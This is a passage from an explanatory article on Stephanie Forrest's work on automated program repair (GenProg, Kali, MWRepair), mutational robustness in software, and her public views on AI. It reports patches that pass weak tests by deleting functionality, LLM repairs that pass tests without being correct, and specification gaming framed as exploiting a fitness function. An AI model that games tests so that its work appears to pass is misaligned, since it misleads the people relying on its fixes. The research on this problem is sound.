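Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches from the 105-bug study. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether a program exited normally, not whether its output was right. When the researchers checked the output as well, GenProg had a patch that passed the tests for only 18 of the 55 bugs. They read those patches and judged that GenProg had correctly fixed two bugs. Most of the patches just deleted functionality, so the researchers built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality. Kali produced patches that passed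 the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, and it correctly fixed three.

The other study, by Edward Smith, Earl Barr, Yuriy Brun and Claire Le Goues, who had worked on GenProg, used held-out tests. Forrest had helped assemble its benchmark of small programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one from the instructor and one generated by a program. GenProg and a similar tool repaired the programs using one suite, and the researchers graded the results with the other. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Test suites that covered more of the program led to better patches. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. In a related study of the same benchmark, programs GenProg had repaired passed an average of 68.7% of the held-out tests.

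The problem also appeared in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and a third tool called Nopol, on 224 bugs. Together, the tools produced patches that passed the tests for 47 bugs. In the later journal version, the researchers judged that the tools had correctly fixed only nine of them.

In a 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's four creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues) agree that tests are always partial and that someone can always write an incorrect program that passes them. But they think the usual standard of correctness, comparison with the developers' own fix, is probably too strict, because a bug can be fixed in endless ways. Their example is a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag. The developers' fix had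 no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only about 30 tags, so in practice the two fixes behave identically.

They also defend some deletions, arguing that if a vulnerability is severe and nobody is available to fix it, losing a little-used feature may be better than leaving the server open to attack. For patches that a programmer will review, they cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, while overfitting suggestions reduced those chances by a smaller amount.

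The two sides still differ over what counts as a repair. Qi and colleagues count the loss of an intended feature as a failure, while GenProg's creators want to know who used the feature and what the alternative was. That question is reasonable for the PHP patch, where they had real traffic to answer it, but nobody has collected such evidence for most of the 55 repairs. The complaint about strict comparison with human fixes is weaker against Qi and colleagues, who did not require a patch to match the developers' text. It also doesn't justify the patches for the 37 bugs that failed the original tests once somebody checked the output.

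Large language models, which learn to write code from huge collections of existing text, have since taken over much of this work, but their fixes can also pass the tests without being correct. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 such systems and lists checking correctness beyond the tests among the remaining problems. According to *Automated Program Repair* (2024), a survey that Forrest wrote with Joseph Renzullo, Pemma Reiter and Weimer, the most popular benchmarks predate language models, so the models' training data may include the benchmark bugs and their fixes. A high score may then partly reflect memory. GenProg did not have that advantage, because it could copy code only from the program it was repairing.

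## Why software tolerates random changes, and what Forrest says about AI

Forrest and her collaborators found that about a third of random edits to a program cause no harm that tests can detect. That is more than one would expect, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. In their 2025 retrospective, GenProg's creators, Le Goues and colleagues, are not surprised that language models can write code by predicting text, and find it more surprising that random changes can ever repair a program.

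### Measuring mutational robustness

A neutral mutation is a random change to a program that leaves its tested behavior as it was. Mutational robustness is the fraction of random changes that are neutral:

mutational robustness = (mutants that compile and pass every test) / (all mutants)

Each mutant is a copy of the program with one change, and the original program must pass every test. For example, this short program adds two numbers after dropping any minus signs:

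```
1  if a < 0, replace a with -a
2  if b < 0, replace b with -b
3  print a + b
```

Suppose there are two tests. One runs the program on 3 and 4, the other on −3 and 4, and both expect 7. If the only possible changes are deleting a line and swapping two lines, there are six mutants:

| Change | Output for 3 and 4 | Output for −3 and 4 | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete line 1 | 7 | 1 | No |
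| Delete line 2 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Delete line 3 | none | none | No |
| Swap lines 1 and 2 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Swap lines 1 and 3 | 7 | 1 | No |
| Swap lines 2 and 3 | 7 | 7 | Yes |

Three of the six are neutral, so the program's mutational robustness is 50%. But two of those three are wrong, because they no longer handle a negative b. A third test, on 3 and −4, would expose both and reduce the robustness to one in six, or 17%. Swapping lines 1 and 2 stays neutral however many tests we add, because the order of the two steps never affects the answer. High robustness can therefore mean that a program has many correct versions, or just that its tests are weak.

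### Robustness in 22 programs

*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2014), which Forrest co-wrote, measured how well 22 programs tolerated random changes. Fourteen were in everyday use, including the search tool grep and the web server lighttpd. Four came from a well-known collection for research on testing, and four were short sorting programs. The researchers copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code and single instructions in the assembly code, a readable form of the instructions the processor runs. They made at least 200 mutants of each program for each kind of change. On average, 36.8% of the mutants were neutral. The lowest result was 21.2%, and the highest was 90.4%, for the assembly code of the image library libtiff.

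The researchers took several steps to rule out weak tests as the explanation. They changed only code that the tests run, because a change to code that never runs is bound to be neutral. When several mutants compiled to the same optimized code, they counted them once. The sorting programs, whose tests exercise every instruction, still averaged 26.7%. The four research programs, each with 1,608 to 13,494 tests, averaged 29.8%. The researchers also read 35 neutral variants of a bubble sort program and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed from the original only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did some redundant work.

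These checks are convincing for small programs with good tests, where about a quarter of random changes really are harmless, but less convincing for large programs. The everyday programs averaged 43.7% robustness, but their tests ran less than 40% of their statements on average, and the 90.4% for libtiff came from only ten tests. For the assembly code of oggenc, an audio encoder, the figure rose from 22.1% to 72.3% when the researchers used a different, larger test suite, perhaps because it ran different parts of the program. A test can also run code without checking its results. When the only test for bubble sort was whether it finished without crashing, its robustness was 84.8%, compared with 27.3% under the proper tests.

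Robustness also depends on the kinds of change. Schulte and colleagues concede that a competent programmer could probably design mutations to produce any level of robustness. The 36.8% figure is an average across three simple types of edit and tests of very uneven quality, so it is not a fixed property of software.

### Repairing bugs before anyone finds them

A neutral mutant may behave differently from the original on inputs that no test covers. In the toy example, the differences made the program worse, but a difference might sometimes fix a bug. To find out how often, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back the tests that would reveal them. They generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, then ran the held-back tests.

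In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed a test that the original failed. Altogether, the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, as judged by one test per bug. Only 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed a bug. Most of these changed code more than five lines away from the bug, so the faulty code was still there but no longer caused the failure.

The researchers suggest running a mixed population of variants on the same input, much as N-versioning does with programs written by different teams. A disagreement would reveal a bug, and the variants that behaved correctly would indicate a fix. Somebody would still have to decide which variants were correct. The variants also tended to fix the same bugs. When the researchers planted 15 bugs in one program and picked ten variants that each fixed a bug, the ten fixed only 1.7 different bugs on average. Their estimate that 5,000 variants could fix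 as many as 1,000 bugs in the Firefox browser is little more than a guess, because it extends a straight line from that one program.

### Neutral networks and epistasis

Programs that pass the same tests and are linked by single neutral changes form a neutral network. Schulte and colleagues explored one by making 250 successive neutral changes to an insertion sort of fewer than 200 lines of assembly code. They ended with 100 variants that still passed every test. Biologists think such networks help populations evolve, because a population can drift across them without losing fitness until it is one mutation away from an improvement. Random-mutation hill climbing had the same advantage on the royal road function R1, where it could keep changing bits that did not affect the score.

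Neutral changes can still affect one another. If a program checks for the same error twice, deleting either check is harmless, but deleting both is not. Biologists call it epistasis when the effect of one change depends on another. Epistasis can also be positive, as when two changes fix a bug that neither fixes alone. Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space*, found that only 4.63% of the repairs in their searches depended on positive epistasis. The share was much higher among unique repairs, at 62.5%, probably because the searches kept finding the same few simple repairs.

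Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023), in *Evolving Software*, asked how many neutral mutations a program can take at once. They tested a measurement-conversion program called units, which has about 1,000 lines. Of its 41,344 possible single mutations, 14,726 (35.6%) were neutral. They then combined these neutral mutations in random sets, and with 190 in a set, half of the resulting programs still passed the original tests. Without first screening for neutral mutations, if each mutation had a 30% chance of being neutral, ten together would leave a program working about six times in a million.

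Each extra mutation is another chance to fix a bug, but it also adds to the risk of a harmful interaction. Renzullo and colleagues therefore model the probability of a successful patch as

a × n × e^(−bn) + c

where n is the number of mutations, a is the benefit of each one, b reflects the harmful interactions, and c is a constant. This curve peaks at n = 1/b. For units, b can be estimated from the earlier result: if half of the programs survive 190 mutations, b is ln 2 / 190, or 0.00365, which puts the peak at about 274. The researchers observed it at 271. There, 2.2% of the sets fixed the bug, a hundred times the rate for single mutations.

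On average, working at the peak made patches 42 times as common for seven bugs in C programs, but only seven times as common for ten bugs in Java programs. For four of the Java bugs, a single mutation was best.

Their repair system, MWRepair, has to find the peak during each repair because the peak's position differs from bug to bug. It prepares a pool of neutral mutations before anyone reports a bug. When a failing test arrives, MWRepair chooses a number, applies that many mutations from the pool, and runs the tests. If the result does at least as well as the original program, similar numbers become slightly more likely in later attempts. Once a set passes every test, MWRepair removes the unnecessary mutations. One patch began as a set of 127 mutations, of which only one was necessary.

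On a benchmark of 357 Java bugs, MWRepair patched 54 and repaired 16 of them correctly. One Java version of GenProg patched 21 bugs and repaired six correctly, and another patched 30 and repaired two correctly. MWRepair fixed one bug that no earlier tool had fixed, by changing two similar functions in a date-formatting library. But 38 of its 54 patches did not meet the researchers' standard of correctness, so overfitting remained a problem, as it had been with GenProg. Some deep-learning tools repaired more bugs. The best, CURE, repaired 53, although its creators had given it the line containing each bug.

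Neutral mutations can also make a program faster, because a change that doesn't affect its output may still affect its running time. Forrest, Liou and colleagues used this in GEVO, a system that evolves code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. In *A Biological Perspective on Evolutionary Computation* (2021), Miikkulainen and Forrest cite GEVO as an example of neutral mutations improving execution times.

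### Is software becoming more like biology?

The discovery that many random changes to a program have no visible effect helped convince Forrest that computing is "becoming more like biology over time". In her 2026 interview with ASU News, she said that people instead think of a program as a "glass house of cards" that collapses at a touch.

Le Goues and colleagues also argue that software development has variation, selection and inheritance, the three ingredients of Darwinian evolution. Programmers introduce variation whenever they edit code, and when they combine libraries from different sources they do something like crossover. Other people copy the code that works well, so it spreads, while unsuccessful code disappears. Sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code, speed up the process.

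On this view, software is part of a complex adaptive system in Holland's sense, in which programmers, users, attackers and programs keep changing in response to one another. Forrest thinks engineers are badly prepared for this. Asked what she would do with $100 million, she said she would develop a new approach to engineering for systems in evolving environments (Campbell, 2024, *Stephanie Forrest’s unique integration of computation, biology and health*). Her examples included bacteria that resist antibiotics, social networks that spread disinformation, and self-driving cars. She said the challenge "could be key to our survival as a species".

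Researchers have measured the share of neutral mutations in software, the effect of combining them, and the number of bugs they fix. The comparison with organisms is looser, because a gene and a line of code are very different units. Schulte and colleagues mention estimates that roughly 30% of mutations in hominids and almost 40% of gene deletions in yeast are neutral, close to their own figure for software, but they warn against drawing conclusions from the resemblance.

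They also suggest that software became robust through a kind of natural selection, with programmers unknowingly doing the selecting, but none of their experiments tests this. Short sorting programs, which have needed little long-term maintenance, are also fairly robust, and the toy program above has a harmless swap despite having no history. Some robustness may exist because the same program can be written in many ways. Supporting Forrest's claim that computing is *becoming* more like biology would also require comparing older and newer software, which these studies do not do. Le Goues and colleagues treat the cause of the robustness, and the influence of evolution on software as a whole, as open questions.

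### Forrest's public statements on AI

Forrest's 2021 article with Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, compared biological evolution with evolutionary computation, a family of methods that includes genetic algorithms. They found three main differences. Evolutionary computation uses small populations and strong selection, which quickly remove neutral or slightly harmful mutations that might have led somewhere useful. It usually encodes a solution directly, whereas an organism develops from its genes through interactions with its environment. It has also never produced a major transition, such as the one from single cells to multicellular life. They recommended weaker selection, larger populations and longer runs, and admitted that biologists cannot yet explain how major transitions happen.

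The article also describes specification gaming in evolutionary terms. Miikkulainen and Forrest point out that when a bug repair exploits a weak test suite, it is cleverly exploiting the environment that the fitness function creates. In nature, there is no distinction between such an exploit and a real solution.

Forrest made a bolder forecast in Arizona State University's *Cyber-evolution* (2021), saying that evolutionary computation was "poised to provide the next generation of advances in AI". A year later, in *AI reflections in 2021*, a feature in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, she and Miikkulainen hoped that 2022 would bring wider recognition of its role in AI and more large-scale experiments. They explained that they had written their 2021 article because a survey had found that evolutionary computation often produces surprising solutions, but they thought that to rival biology,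 solutions should at least be useful, economical and robust too.

Other researchers were interested but more cautious. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, a 2021 report that cites the article, finds evolution promising as a route to general intelligence because nobody would need a complete plan for building it. But it warns that natural selection looks simple only if one ignores its rich biological and ecological settings.

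The forecast was only partly right. The main advances since 2021 have come from large language models, which learn mostly by gradually adjusting a single network, not by evolving a population. Evolution is now being combined with these models. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to develop further. The language model makes informed changes where GenProg made blind ones, but the search still depends on a score that measures the right thing.

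On April 11, 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Forrest discussed AI with Cris Moore and Melanie Moses at a public event in Santa Fe. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement, *AI* (2023), listed the topics as bias, whether AI produces anything new, and how democracies should govern it. In *Forrest explores AI pros and cons on expert panel*, Alvarado quotes Forrest as saying that "so much of what we do as humans is just prediction", and reports her suggestion that the way AI fills gaps in a conversation may not be so different from human intelligence. Alvarado also quotes a remark, without identifying the speaker, that the engineers who built these systems don't yet know how to interrogate them or repair them when they fail.

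Forrest's concerns in the 2024 interview were more practical. She told Campbell that many technological problems arose because the people who develop and sell technology were isolated from those who live with it. One of her examples was machine learning systems biased against protected groups.

In the 2025 retrospective, Forrest and GenProg's other creators discuss code written by AI. Their conversations with programmers in industry suggested that programmers, who used to have little patience with tools that were sometimes wrong, were now willing to accept slightly incorrect suggestions from systems such as ChatGPT and correct them. They therefore expect that training programmers to judge proposed patches will become more important. They also report a view that language models may struggle with newly discovered security flaws, because the models' training data contain few similar cases. They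 wrote this in January 2025, and models have since become much better at programming.

They also consider the reverse, using automated repair on AI models, which might make the models safer and more trustworthy. They expect this to be difficult, in part because the models are very large. Ordinary software often comes with tests or a specification, but a model's intended behavior may be defined only by its training data, which makes it harder to judge whether a repair is good. It is also unclear how people should supervise the repairs, because they cannot easily interpret a model.

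Forrest's most detailed policy statement is *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025), which she signed with ten others. In it, she and her co-authors argue that courts should not use AI whose reasoning defendants, lawyers and judges cannot understand. They compare an opaque system to a witness whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. They want an explanation of the data a system uses and the logic it applies, clear enough for the people affected to follow and for outsiders to test. They consider publishing the source code neither necessary nor sufficient.

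They also want systems to report how uncertain their estimates are, and to give probabilities instead of labels such as "high risk", because mock jurors greatly overestimate the probabilities behind such labels. The same system may be biased in one city but not in another, and its accuracy can change over time. If a new program lowers the risk that defendants pose, for example, a system trained on older data will overestimate it. Moore and colleagues therefore call for periodic audits in every jurisdiction that uses such systems. California already requires one every three years for the algorithms that assess defendants before trial. The researchers also want independent validation of software that produces forensic evidence, such as DNA analysis.

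None of these articles and interviews discusses the possibility that people could lose control of AI or that AI could cause a catastrophe.
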